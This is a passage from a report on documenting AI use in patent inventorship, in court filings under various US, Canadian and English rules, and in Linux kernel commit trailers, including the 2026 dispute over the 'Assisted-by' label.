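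| 12 March: reasons for choosing the 12 and dropping the rest | Evidence that the chemist did more than recognise a good output | May show when number 83 became a settled idea |
| 20 March: a workable route for making number 83 | Part of conceiving a compound | Same |
| 6 May: test results and the chemist's conclusions | Could show a significant contribution, if conception had to wait for a successful experiment | May fix the date of conception, under court decisions on unpredictable fields |

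The entries for 12 March, 20 March and 6 May matter under both versions, which differ most on the prompt. Under the 2024 version, a carefully built prompt could count as a contribution in its own right, even if the chemist had no idea what structures it would return. Under the 2025 version, the same prompt is an instruction to an instrument, and the chemist must still show a definite idea of molecule 83.

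The entry for 20 March matters, though it looks like routine planning, because the Federal Circuit has held that conceiving a compound requires an operative method of making it as well as an idea of its structure. The test results matter because chemistry is often unpredictable, and in some cases courts have found that nobody conceived a compound until an experiment succeeded. The 2025 guidance does not discuss this doctrine, but the decisions that established it still stand.

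The USPTO's *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer*, a worked example that applies the 2024 guidance, resembles this case but doesn't settle it. In the example, an existing model scores about 20,000 known compounds for how strongly they bind to a mutated protein. A professor picks the top six, a postdoctoral fellow makes them, and together the two change the structure of the best one to reduce its side effects. Both are inventors of the modified compound. The colleague who ran the model is not an inventor, because formatting the inputs and sorting the outputs took only ordinary skill. The data scientist who trained and maintained the model for general use isn't one either. In a second scenario, the professor and the colleague build a new generative model for this specific problem and claim its output unchanged. Both are inventors because they designed the model that produced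 the compound.

The chemist with molecule 83 neither modified the output nor built the model, so neither scenario applies. Older disputes between human chemists could support or weaken the chemist's claim. In *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), a researcher who screened compounds and first confirmed that one was active was not its inventor, because someone else had already conceived the structure. In *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), nobody had conceived the active compound beforehand, and the researcher who identified it among several was the inventor. If only people can conceive, nobody had conceived molecule 83 before the chemist chose it, and *Bergendahl* is the better match. A court that treated the model's list like a colleague's earlier idea would find *MacMillan* closer. The strength of the chemist's claim then depends on the entry for 12 March. "Took the twelve with the highest scores" is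 a weak reason. The chemist would have a much better one if the entry recorded that number 83 could reach a second pocket in the enzyme, and why that should make it more selective.

The case is much easier if the chemist changes the molecule. Suppose the May tests show that number 83 also blocks a related enzyme the body needs. The chemist works out which part of the structure is responsible, replaces it and claims the new version. A dated sketch with the reasoning beside it would be strong evidence under either set of guidance, provided the model did not suggest the replacement too.

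Nixon Peabody's lawyers similarly say that instructing a model to search certain patients' gene data for genes that meet stated conditions helps to show that the AI was carrying out a person's plan. If the prompt was as loose as "find every possible therapy in the cancer data", they would want evidence of creative selection or testing afterwards. They also suggest that companies add a question about AI to the internal forms employees use to report inventions.

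Published research often omits details needed in a patent dispute. Goldstein and Holman discuss a 2025 project in which generative models produced nearly 30 million candidate antibiotics and the researchers made 22. One of them, DN1, worked well against *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections. The attorneys could not tell whether the software picked the 22 alone or with people's help, which the chemist's entry for 12 March would record. They say they cannot judge the inventorship of the real molecule without the researchers' testimony.

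The notebook should also record colleagues' contributions. If another chemist devised an inventive way to make number 83, that person may be a joint inventor, as in *Falana v. Kent State University* (2012), where a specific synthesis method counted as a contribution to conceiving the compounds. The *Pannu* factors apply to disputes between humans under both versions of the guidance, and the owner can lose the patent if a joint inventor is omitted, as in *Fortress Iron*.

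A full log may prove that the chemist contributed very little, and an opponent can demand it in a lawsuit. Keeping no log is hardly safer. Nixon Peabody's lawyers warn that public AI tools can leave records that opponents may obtain, and can also endanger trade secrets. If the log shows that no person conceived the molecule, it is better to learn that before filing, while there is time to improve on the molecule or keep it as a trade secret.

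### AI in the patent paperwork

The USPTO covers the use of AI tools to prepare applications and other filings in separate guidance from April 2024. The guidance creates no general duty to disclose that a tool drafted a claim or a reply to an examiner. A person must sign, and whoever presents a document to the office certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry and that the facts have support, much as lawyers do in federal court under Rule 11. Assuming that a tool's output is accurate does not count as a reasonable inquiry.

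Drafting tools can also create inventorship problems. If the chemist's lawyer asks one to broaden the claim, it might add fluorinated versions of molecule 83 that the chemist never considered and that perhaps no human conceived. If the lawyer knows that no human conceived them, the duty to disclose applies, even though the use of the tool would not otherwise need mentioning. Dated drafts of the claims that note who or what proposed each addition would let the lawyer catch this before filing. The November 2025 notice withdrew the February inventorship guidance but not the April document.

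### What other patent offices accept

Thaler's applications reached 18 jurisdictions, and the results show how much depends on wording. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, ruled on his case on 11 June 2024 (*X ZB 5/22*). It held that only a person can be an inventor, and that applicants can and must name one even when an AI system found the invention. Naming a person on the official form is not enough if the applicant also asks to add to the description that an AI generated or created the invention. But if the form clearly names a person, a note that this person prompted a specified AI system to generate the invention is legally irrelevant, and the patent office may not reject the application because of it.

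The German court also requires much less of the human than US law does. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Germany*, the person's influence need not be inventive or substantial. The chemist who requested 200 molecules would probably qualify as an inventor in Germany based on the prompt and the choice of 12, whereas in the United States those entries would only be a starting point for arguing conception.

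In *T 0528/25 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2026), a board of appeal at the European Patent Office (EPO) took a compatible view of the law but dismissed Thaler's appeal on 5 February 2026. This time Thaler had named himself as inventor and attached an addendum to the form. The board accepted that applicants can name an inventor for something developed with AI, because such work requires some human input and the office can identify a person who made a causal contribution, as Just Patent Law (2026) reports. The EPO does not check whether the named person devised the invention, according to CMS's *DABUS at the European Patent Office*, but the form must identify a human being clearly and unambiguously. An applicant who wants to record AI's role at the EPO would be wise to do so outside the inventor designation.

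Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that only people can be inventors, and the High Court later rejected Thaler's argument that he qualified as the inventor because he had caused the invention, according to The Artificial Inventor Project. The project also reports that a Swiss court took a position similar to Germany's in 2025, and that South Africa, which does not examine the substance of applications, granted a patent in 2021 with DABUS as inventor. Appeals were still pending in Canada, China, South Korea, Brazil and New Zealand in March 2026.

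These differences affect anyone who files abroad first and then in the United States. Applicants normally ask the USPTO to honour the date of the earlier foreign filing, which can decide whether the invention still counts as new. The office refuses if the foreign application names an AI tool as the sole inventor, even if the other country accepts this. If the foreign application names a person and an AI system together, the US data sheet must list only the person.

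### Copyright registration

US copyright applicants must describe the human contribution on the application itself, whereas patent applicants keep that record in a notebook. Under a March 2023 Copyright Office rule, copyright applicants must disclose AI-generated material, briefly explain what the human author contributed, and exclude the AI-generated parts from their claim unless those parts are trivial. The rule exists because copyright covers only human authorship, which a federal court called a "bedrock requirement" when it rejected Thaler's attempt to register an image with his AI as author. The Supreme Court declined to hear that case in March 2026 (Holland & Knight, 2026). *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Copyright Office registered the text and arrangement of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* but refused the AI-generated images.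 A patent claim to a single molecule can't be divided into human and AI parts in this way, so the patent owner has to show that a person conceived all of it.

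## Recording AI use in a court filing

A lawyer who used AI on a brief may have to describe that use in the brief itself, whereas a US patent applicant can keep the record in a private notebook. The required wording depends on the court, the judge and the type of document. The lawyer has to find the applicable rule, decide whether it covers the tool, add any required statement, and check every case, statute and other legal source the brief cites. It is also wise to keep enough records to answer a judge's questions months later.

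### How the US rules spread

Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court in Dallas issued the first widely reported US order on generative AI in filings at the end of May 2023, days after news broke that New York lawyers had cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Starr required lawyers to file a certificate when they first appeared in a case, promising either that generative AI would draft no part of any filing or that a person would check whatever it drafted against print law reports or a traditional legal database. Because lawyers signed before writing their briefs, the certificate could not show which briefs contained AI-drafted text.

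Other judges followed within weeks. EDRM's *Judicial Orders*, a table from a legal technology organisation, lists Judge Michael Baylson in Philadelphia on 6 June, Judge Roy Ferguson of a Texas state court on 9 June and Judge Michael Newman in southern Ohio on 14 July. A local rule for the Eastern District of Texas followed on 1 December. An early count in Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* found 23 standing orders, from about 2% of the more than 1,600 US district and magistrate judges. Most allowed AI-generated content if filers disclosed it and certified that it was accurate. By late 2025, reported totals had reached the hundreds.

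Some courts decided against such orders. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes in Chicago, one of the first to require disclosure in 2023, later withdrew the requirement as unnecessary. The US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a certificate much like Starr's in November 2023 but decided in June 2024 not to adopt it. The court reminded lawyers that they already had to check their briefs and that using AI would not excuse a violation. A fake citation already broke the rules, whether or not AI produced it, so a certificate would have added little to the court's power to punish, though it might still have prompted a hurried lawyer to look up the cases.

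The bankruptcy court in San Diego sided with Starr. On 5 December 2025, in *Gladstone v. Peatross* (2025), one of its judges considered whether to sanction a lawyer over a motion prepared with generative AI. Twelve days later, in *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025), the court announced General Order 210, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The order covers all pleadings, motions and papers in the bankruptcy court for the Southern District of California, but not filings in the separate district court. Filers use a one-page form, the court's *Disclosure and Certification on Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), which has a blank for the AI programs they used and a printed certification that they checked the paper's factual and legal accuracy with print reporters, traditional databases or other reliable means "outside of AI".

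Two weeks after that order took effect, the chief judge of Miami-Dade County's trial courts issued Administrative Order 26-04, the Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants*. Anyone who used generative AI to prepare a filing had to disclose it on the face of the document and certify that they had independently verified all factual assertions, authorities and citations. Failing to disclose AI use was itself a violation, with penalties ranging from striking the filing to contempt proceedings. The Supreme Court of Florida has since barred lower courts from requiring AI disclosures and instead made every signature on a filing a promise about its citations.

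In Colorado, a constitutional challenge to Judge Wang's certification requirement failed in April 2026. The plaintiff in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* argued that a standing order on AI, apparently the one that took effect in December 2025, compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, denied due process and equal protection, and intruded on work product, the preparatory material that US law largely shields from a lawyer's opponents. Wang rejected all of these arguments as "without merit", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026).

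The blog, written mostly by law professors, argues more fully for the result. Courts have long required briefs to include statements such as word counts, proof that the other side received a copy, and the names of those who paid for an outside group's brief. They also restrict what lawyers may say in court. This argument is strong on free speech and probably more durable than the ruling, which came from the judge who wrote the order and binds no other court. It is weaker on work product, because an order to hand over prompts could reveal a good deal about how a lawyer prepared a case, while a word count reveals nothing about that.

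### Finding the rule of the court and the judge

An American filer may have to check the national rules, the district's local rules, the court's general orders, the judge's standing order and any order in the case. The page-one notice in Dallas comes from a local rule, so it applies before every judge in the district, while Wang's certification applies only in Wang's cases. Another Colorado judge, John Kane, and Magistrate Judge José Arteaga in Philadelphia put their requirements in their general policies and procedures, according to *Judges' AI orders keep trickling in as fake citations persist*, so a search for documents with "AI" in the title could miss them.

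Courts in the same city can have different disclosure rules. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Standing Order Requiring Disclosure of the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from its Orlando division, requires every filing to certify whether the filer used AI. State courts in the city may not require disclosure, so a lawyer who moves a case from state to federal court there, as defendants often do, may have to start certifying whether they used AI. The requirement can also change when a case passes to another judge.

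Published trackers can help a filer find a rule, but the filer should read the text on the court's own site on the day of filing and save a dated copy. Wang's order and the San Diego form took effect within a month of each other, and a lawyer who reused the closing page of a November brief could have failed to comply with both.

### Deciding whether the tool counts

Courts define AI very differently. The Illinois 19th Judicial Circuit Court's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Litigation* (2025) covers "any technology that simulates human intelligence", including systems that generate recommendations or predictions and AI applications made for lawyers. Read literally, this definition would include a spelling checker that suggests corrections.

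Judge Christopher Boyko of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio bans the use of AI in preparing filings. The *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI* exempts information gathered from legal search engines such as Westlaw and LexisNexis, and from Google and Bing. This exemption made sense when search engines returned lists of links, but Google now often shows an AI-written answer above the links. A lawyer who copies a sentence from that answer puts AI text into a filing through an exempt search engine.

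The San Diego bankruptcy court defines AI use by what the tool did. Its form covers content that a program creates in response to a prompt, whether in the first draft or in later additions. It "typically" excludes spelling and grammar checkers, predictive text, paraphrasing tools and text polishers. This definition is clearer than the Illinois one, but it doesn't settle whether a lawyer who asks ChatGPT to tighten a paragraph must report it, since that involves both a prompt and text polishing. Researchers who submit papers to Elsevier face similar uncertainty about what counts as a substantive change.

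In a court that only requires notice, it is sensible for a lawyer who is unsure whether to disclose AI use to do so, since it takes only one extra sentence. In Judge Boyko's court, that sentence could be an admission that the lawyer broke the judge's ban, so the lawyer should ask first or do the work without the tool.

### Writing the statement

Filers before Judge Wang and in the Orlando division must certify either that they used AI or that they did not. Wang wants everyone who helped draft the filing to sign. The duty to review AI-drafted language applies even if someone later edited it. The certification does not count towards the page limit. Wang may strike a filing that lacks one without considering its substance, though the party can file again.

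Wang offers two sample certifications, and the one for filers who used AI differs from the rule. It names ChatGPT, states that the client knew of and consented to its use, and confirms that the lawyers manually reviewed all the authorities they cited. The rule does not mention client consent, but it requires a promise that a person reviewed the AI-drafted language for accuracy, which the sample omits. Wang describes the samples as acceptable, so copying one should be safe. A lawyer who adds the missing promise complies with both the rule and the sample.

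Judge Arteaga asks for more detail than most. A filer who used generative AI must:

1. disclose that fact;
2. identify exactly which portions contain AI-generated content;
3. name the tool and explain how they used it;
4. certify that they verified every citation to the law or to the case record.

If a chatbot drafted the facts section of a brief, the statement might read: "Counsel used ChatGPT to draft paragraphs 4 to 11 from the exhibits, then compared each sentence with the exhibit it cites. Counsel wrote the remaining paragraphs and has verified every citation to the law and the record." The Miami wording would also be true of this brief, but it would not tell the judge which paragraphs ChatGPT drafted. The San Diego form has a blank for the program's name but not for the passages it drafted.

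Arteaga's second item is the hardest to get right. Someone who accepts a generated paragraph, rewrites half of it and later asks the tool to shorten the rest cannot easily separate the generated text from their own afterwards. Marking generated passages as they are added to the draft is much easier.

### Checking every authority

A lawyer should open each authority in a legal database and confirm that the case exists and that its name, court, date and citation match the brief. The lawyer should then compare each quotation word for word and check whether the decision supports the point the brief makes, which is harder. A real case cited for something it never decided can mislead a judge as badly as an invented one, and a search that only confirms the case exists will not catch the error. The lawyer should also check whether a higher court has since reversed the decision.

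The San Diego certification rules out asking another chatbot to do the confirming. So, in effect, did Starr's original certificate.

Facts need checking as well as legal citations. The eleven false quotations in the KIPP Texas case came from job descriptions, so checking every legal citation would not have caught them. Miami-Dade's certification also covered factual assertions, San Diego's also covers factual accuracy, and Arteaga's also covers citations to the record. Florida's new signature rule covers only the legal authorities, although lawyers have other duties about facts.

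A table is enough to record the checks, with a row for each authority and exhibit, and columns for where the checker opened it, whether the quotation matched, who checked it and when. Most courts never see this table, but if a judge later questions a citation, it helps show whether the error was a single slip or nobody checked the brief.

### Keeping what the judge may ask for

Several courts require a short statement in the filing and can ask for more detail later. In Dallas, the judge can order a party to identify the parts that AI prepared. In San Francisco, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang's standing order requires disclosure and certification, according to Daily Journal's *How lawyers can navigate AI and cybersecurity*. Kang also tells lawyers to keep records that would let them identify the AI-generated text if the court asks. The prompts and the tool's answers are the obvious records to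 keep, since a lawyer can compare them with the final brief.

A lawyer might reasonably ask a chatbot to "find the weakest point in our argument about the deadline" but not want an opponent to see the prompt. Lawyers therefore have good reason to keep prompts in the case file, apart from the filing, and to claim work-product protection if a judge demands them. If the judge needs to know only which paragraphs a tool drafted, a marked-up copy of the brief may be enough and would not expose the prompts.

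The file should therefore contain the tool's name and version, the prompts and outputs, the drafts with AI-generated passages marked, the table of checks and the dated copy of the rule. A lawyer can collect these in minutes while working, but may not be able to reconstruct them a year later, when the chatbot's history is gone.

### What Canadian courts and tribunals ask for

Tom Macintosh Zheng, a former commercial litigator, reported in *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* (July 2026) that 167 of the 249 (67.1%) had no AI policy. The other 82 had rules or guidance for the parties who appear before them; 19 required disclosure and six prohibited some use of AI. By early July, Canadian courts and tribunals had flagged invented citations in 186 decisions, up from just over 111 in March.

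Macintosh Zheng sorts the policies into four kinds. The most common kind consists only of warnings. Superior courts in Alberta, Quebec, Nova Scotia and Newfoundland and Labrador tell parties to be cautious, verify citations and remember that they are responsible for what they file, but don't require them to add anything to the document.

In June 2023, Manitoba's Court of King's Bench and Yukon's Supreme Court became the first to require parties to state how they had used AI. The Federal Court, which hears matters such as immigration and intellectual property, followed in December 2023. It requires a declaration in the first paragraph of any document that contains AI-generated content, though very few filers make one. The Saskatchewan Labour Relations Board requires a single sentence, while the Alberta Utilities Commission requires the paragraph numbers and an explanation of how the party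 used AI. British Columbia's Provincial Court lets the judge decide whether to ask.

A third approach is to make filers certify that the authorities they cite are authentic. Ontario's civil rules require this certificate in every factum, the Canadian name for a written brief, whether or not AI was used, so filers don't have to work out which tools count. The Ontario Land Tribunal combines disclosure and certification in one declaration, and the Supreme Court of Yukon added a certification in 2026 to the disclosure it already required.

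The remaining policies prohibit particular uses of AI. None of the six bodies bans it for legal research, so none goes as far as Judge Boyko. Two labour boards, Manitoba's and the federal Canada Industrial Relations Board, do not accept AI-generated affidavits or witness statements, and British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal bars evidence that AI created or altered. Others restrict what parties may enter into AI tools. British Columbia's Health Professions Review Board forbids parties to enter any part of the case record, so a lawyer could not use a chatbot to summarise the exhibits, even accurately.

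Macintosh Zheng concludes that at more than 90% of these bodies, a party can prepare a whole case with AI without having to disclose it. The percentage counts a small licensing tribunal and a busy provincial court equally, so it does not measure the share of Canadian filings that no disclosure rule covers. Macintosh Zheng recommends that bodies without a policy require disclosure but promise not to hold it against the party, explain how to verify a case, and say what someone should do after finding their own mistake. British Columbia's Property Assessment Appeal Board already tells parties to correct the record as soon as they discover an error. The promise seems the most valuable of these recommendations, because a party who expects to be punished for disclosing AI use has a reason not to disclose it.

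### The proposals for England and Wales

In England and Wales, judicial guidance from October 2025 told judges that lawyers who use AI responsibly generally need not mention it, though this depends on context. The Civil Justice Council, an official body that reviews the civil courts, set up a working group to consider whether to go further. The group's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (February 2026), proposed declarations about AI for some types of document but not others.

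| Document | February 2026 proposal |
|---|---|
| Statement of case (the formal claim or defence) | No AI statement, if it names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility |
| Skeleton argument (the written outline of a party's legal case) | Same |
| Witness statement for an earlier stage than trial | Same |
| Trial witness statement prepared by a lawyer | Lawyer declares that AI did not generate, alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase the evidence |
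| Expert report | Expert names the AI tools and explains their use, apart from administrative tasks such as transcription |

The group gave practical reasons for not requiring a declaration of AI use in advocacy. As AI becomes part of ordinary legal software, lawyers may struggle to say when they have used it. A declaration could also lead to more questions and delay. The group worried that naming the tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software. Its members disagreed about whether they should be concerned about AI research software when its results are used in a skeleton argument.

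Evidence is different because its value depends on whose words it contains. English rules already call for a witness's statement to be in the witness's own words as far as practicable, and a lawyer who asks a model to improve the statement may produce a better account than the witness would have given. Experts may legitimately use AI, but opponents must be able to test how they reached their conclusions. The group cited a 2025 survey in which 20% of 525 expert witnesses had used AI in that role, and a Minnesota case in which an expert's AI-drafted report contained misinformation.

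The group looked at models abroad that are stricter than the English proposals for advocacy. In New South Wales, an affidavit or witness statement must state that AI did not generate its content, and lawyers who used AI on written submissions must verify in the text that the authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant. Singapore requires no statement in advance, but its courts may ask a party to declare that any AI use followed the guidance.

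The Civil Justice Council's final report, published at the end of October 2026, made 15 recommendations. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*, the Council rejected a general duty on lawyers to declare AI use in statements of case, skeleton arguments and other advocacy documents, or to name their tools. *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026) notes that the Council also rejected a requirement to seek the court's permission before using AI.

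The proposal for witnesses changed after consultation. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that witnesses of fact would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statements. The working group stressed that its concern was the result of using AI, not the use itself. Lawyers who prepare and sign a statement would not have to make a declaration unless they gave the statement as witnesses of fact. Experts would declare any AI that had generated or influenced the substance of their reports, in enough detail for the court and the other side to test the evidence.

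Focusing on results avoids the need to list forbidden tools, but "influenced" is a broad word. A witness who used a chatbot to put events in order before speaking to a lawyer may not be able to say whether the chatbot influenced the account.

The report's proposals bind no one until the committee that writes the civil procedure rules acts on them, but judges can act sooner. By 9 November one had told expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use, in line with the report, according to *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026). The largest gap concerns people without lawyers, who were outside the group's remit. Naming a responsible lawyer works because a regulator can discipline that lawyer, but people who argue their own cases have no regulator. The report calls for urgent work on guidance for them.

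### One brief, four places

Suppose a lawyer defends a haulage company and files a brief arguing that the claimant sued too late. ChatGPT drafted the background facts in paragraphs 4 to 11 and suggested six authorities, one of which does not exist. The lawyer wrote the legal argument and never looked up the invented case. The table shows what each place would require if the brief applied local law. Miami has two rows because the Florida Supreme Court overrode the local order.

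| Place and rule | What the brief must disclose about AI | What the lawyer vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| Miami, January 2026 order | That the lawyer used generative AI | Independent checks of every fact, authority and citation |
| Miami, Florida Supreme Court's 2026 rule | Nothing | Authorities that exist and are accurately cited |
| Federal Court of Canada | That the document contains AI-generated content, in the first paragraph | Nothing in the declaration itself |
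| Ontario | Nothing | The authenticity of every authority, in a certificate |
| England and Wales, as proposed | Nothing | The whole document, as the named lawyer |

Under the January order in Miami, the lawyer would write "Generative artificial intelligence was used in the preparation of this filing" and add the certification. The disclosure would be true, but the invented case would make the certification false. Under the state's newer rule, the brief would not mention AI, but by signing it the lawyer would make much the same false promise about the authorities.

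In the Federal Court of Canada, the lawyer could comply fully with the disclosure rule and still file the invented case. The judge would know from the opening declaration to read carefully, but not that the problem was in the authorities rather than in paragraphs 4 to 11. Ontario's certificate is meant to prevent this mistake. The lawyer would have to vouch for all six cases, and would probably discover that one does not exist if they took the certificate seriously. But the certificate covers only authorities, so it would not cover a date that ChatGPT got wrong in paragraph 7.

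The nearest English equivalent of the brief is a skeleton argument, which would include the lawyer's name but no statement about AI use. Citing the invented case would breach the lawyer's existing professional duties. An English court can respond by publicly rebuking the lawyer, ordering them to pay costs, referring them to the regulator, starting contempt proceedings or, in serious cases, referring them to the police.

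The rules apply differently if the lawyer also files a statement from the depot manager, who said, "I think the lorry left on Tuesday", and ChatGPT has tidied this to "The lorry left on Tuesday." In Miami, the January order would probably have required a disclosure, since it covered any "other court record". The Federal Court of Canada's rule covers any document with AI-generated content, so the lawyer would probably have to declare the tidying there too. Ontario's certificate would not apply, because it is part of the factum.

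The trial statement matters most under the English proposals. In February's version, the lawyer could not have signed the declaration for it once ChatGPT had rephrased the manager's words. In the final version, the manager makes the declaration, which depends on whether the tool influenced the substance. Deleting "I think" would count as influencing the substance because it turned a guess into a firm recollection, but correcting the spelling of "lorry" would not. The lawyer could find the change by comparing the statement with notes or a recording of the interview, if anyone had kept them.

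## Recording AI use in a code change

An open-source software project saves every change to its code with a message that explains it, whereas a judge who wants to know how a brief took shape has to ask the lawyer for the drafts. A programmer can mention AI use in a single line of that message, which then stays in the project's history. Linux kernel developers drafted a rule for such a line in December 2025, shortened the line in July 2026 and agreed to abolish it that October. They argued about it on public mailing lists, where anyone can read their reasons.

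### Commits, trailers and the Developer Certificate of Origin

The kernel and most other open-source projects keep their history with Git. Each saved change, called a commit, records what the programmer added and removed, the author's name, the date and a message. The message starts with a one-line summary, continues with an explanation and often ends with trailers, which are lines made up of a label, a colon and a value. "Reviewed-by" names someone who examined the change, and "Fixes" identifies the earlier commit that caused a bug. Software can list every commit with a given trailer in seconds, but it can't reliably find the same information in ordinary prose.

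Most kernel contributors can't add commits to the shared history. They email a proposed change, called a patch, to a mailing list, where other developers comment on it. A maintainer, the developer in charge of that part of the kernel, then applies it. The email contains the commit message, a line of three dashes, any notes for reviewers, and the code. Git saves the message and the code but discards the notes. A contributor who sends several patches together introduces them in a cover letter, which normally stays out of the Git history, although the mailing list's archive keeps it. People who download the kernel's history will therefore see a remark about AI if it is in the commit message, but they have to look up the email to find one in the notes.

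The "Signed-off-by" trailer is the kernel's form of certification. The project introduced it in 2004, while the software company SCO was suing IBM over code it accused IBM of putting into Linux. The line holds the contributor's name and email address, and by adding it the contributor agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin. Contributors certify at least one of three things:

1. they wrote the code, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence;
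2. they based it on earlier work that, as far as they know, has a suitable open-source licence, and that licence lets them submit the changed version;
3. they received it from someone who certified one of these points, and they have not changed it.

Contributors who sign off on a patch also accept that the contribution is public and that the project may keep a record of it, including the sign-off, indefinitely. Maintainers who pass the patch on add their own sign-offs below the first, so the lines show who submitted it and who passed it along.

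The certificate is much older than code-writing models and doesn't suit them well. A contributor can ask a colleague where a function came from, but usually can't tell whether a model has reproduced someone else's code, or under what licence that code was published. The contributor can still sign in good faith, but with less knowledge of the code's origin than the certificate's drafters probably expected.

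### The first version of the rule

The Maintainers Summit is an annual invitation-only meeting of about 30 kernel developers. At the 2025 summit in Tokyo, they agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Sasha Levin promised to document this but not to enforce it. Torvalds doubted that AI use needed its own trailer and thought an ordinary sentence in the commit message would be enough.

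Levin's *README: add AI Coding Assistants section* originally put the policy in the file that introduces newcomers to the source code. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, suggested a separate document, and Levin moved it. Corbet said he would apply the new version if nobody objected, and on 6 January 2026 he reported that nobody had. Torvalds merged it in February, and it shipped in Linux 7.0 in April.

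The policy barred AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line. The person submitting the patch had to review all AI-generated code, check that its licence was compatible with the kernel's, and sign off personally. A separate "Assisted-by" line listed the agent's name, the model version and any specialised analysis programs. Contributors were to leave out everyday tools such as text editors and compilers.

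In April 2026 a contributor named Blake proposed an optional "Acted-By" trailer for AI agents, with digital signatures covering the exact state of the kernel's files. Other developers pointed out that a maintainer often applies a patch to a newer copy of the files than the contributor had, which would invalidate most of the signatures. Blake (2026) accepted this and withdrew the proposal. Blake also retracted a claim that a sign-off needs a legal name, because the kernel had dropped that requirement. The sign-off depends on a person who can answer for the code, and that person may use any name the other developers know them by.

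Contributors usually run a script called checkpatch to catch formatting mistakes before they email a patch. In March, after the policy had entered the kernel, Levin pointed out that the script flagged "Assisted-by" as a non-standard signature and the model's name as an invalid email address. Contributors who followed the new rule got an error message until the script changed.

The line also gave reviewers only the agent's name and version, not how or why it was used. In May, Costa Shulyupin sent a small patch deleting two entries from the kernel's documentation because the drivers they described no longer existed. The message contained the line "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-4-6", as the policy required. Randy Dunlap, who had suggested the clean-up, approved the patch but noticed that the sign-off was below the three dashes, where Git would have discarded it. Dunlap (2026) also asked how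 and why Claude had helped.

### The dispute of July 2026

On 1 July the maintainer Christian Brauner asked why the project collected so much detail. In *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (Brauner, 2026), he complained that the kernel's history had begun to work like free advertising for AI companies. He would have preferred no disclosure rule, since most people outside the core group ignored it anyway. As a compromise he suggested "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), so that reviewers would still know to take care.

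Corbet remembered two reasons for recording the model. The project could find the commits made with a model if a court ruled against its maker in a copyright case, or if the model turned out to tend to introduce a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet would not predict whether either use would ever matter. Other developers had made both arguments in 2025, when the idea of a label first came up, and the complaint about advertising also dates from then.

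The next day Jeff Layton, another maintainer, proposed deleting the requirement altogether. Layton gave three reasons:

1. Not everyone followed the rule, although many people tried to in good faith.
2. The label advertised companies that sell proprietary models.
3. Nobody had explained what the project wanted the information for.

The patch would also have removed a passage from the guide for new contributors warning that leaving out the label "may impede the acceptance of your work". Layton thought Brauner's shorter label was no improvement until the project had worked out what to do with the data and how to make it more reliable.

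Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, objected to all three points. He said that if people did not follow the rule, the project should get them to, and that if they disliked advertising, they could make up a name. He added that the information was already useful to him, and that if he suspected someone had hidden AI use, he could ask, and a contributor who then lied would bear the blame. Layton pressed him on the third point, asking whether he planned to give labelled patches extra review, ignore them, or compile statistics, since the answer would affect what the label should contain.

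Kroah-Hartman (2026) replied that he did not care about statistics. He needed to know how to review the patch, and he would evaluate it differently if a model had helped. He didn't mind what the label contained. Some contributors liked to show off their models, and some companies refused to let employees name them. Theodore Ts'o, another long-standing developer, added that some people work with unreleased models whose names are not public, which makes requiring a name impractical (quoted in Carvalho Chehab, 2026).

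Laurent Pinchart, who maintains media drivers, used the information much as Kroah-Hartman did, to decide how to review a patch and how soon. Pinchart (2026) wanted it in the cover letter or below the three dashes instead of in a trailer, so that reviewers would see it but it would stay out of the Git history. Brauner asked why information that only reviewers use should end up in the history at all. He proposed dropping the kernel-wide rule and letting each part of the project set its own.

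Kroah-Hartman and Pinchart were reading patches as they arrived, so almost any honest note would have met their needs. The uses Corbet described depend on searching the history years later, which requires a permanent label with an exact model name. "Assisted-by: LLM" suited neither purpose well. It stayed in the permanent history, where reviewers no longer needed it, but omitted the model name, which was the main reason for putting a label there.

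People on every side of the debate worried about enforcement. Vlastimil Babka (2026), who works on the kernel's memory management, wrote that a maintainer could not prove that a contributor had used a model, however strongly the patch suggested it, and that people had probably denied it already. Asking contributors directly, as Kroah-Hartman planned, would catch those who had not read the rule but not those willing to lie.

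By 22 July the shorter label had enough support for Corbet to post it for a final check. He was uneasy about setting policy without a clear consensus, and asked the advisory board, where the document had originated, whether it agreed. He also reported that at least one maintainer was removing "Assisted-by" lines from patches before applying them. This meant that a commit could omit AI use that its author had correctly disclosed. Corbet said the practice seemed to undermine the whole policy, and asked whether the change would be enough to stop it.

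Brauner's change was merged. A few hours before Corbet's message, Layton had pointed out that checkpatch rejected the new label, as it had once rejected the old one.

### Labelling the activity

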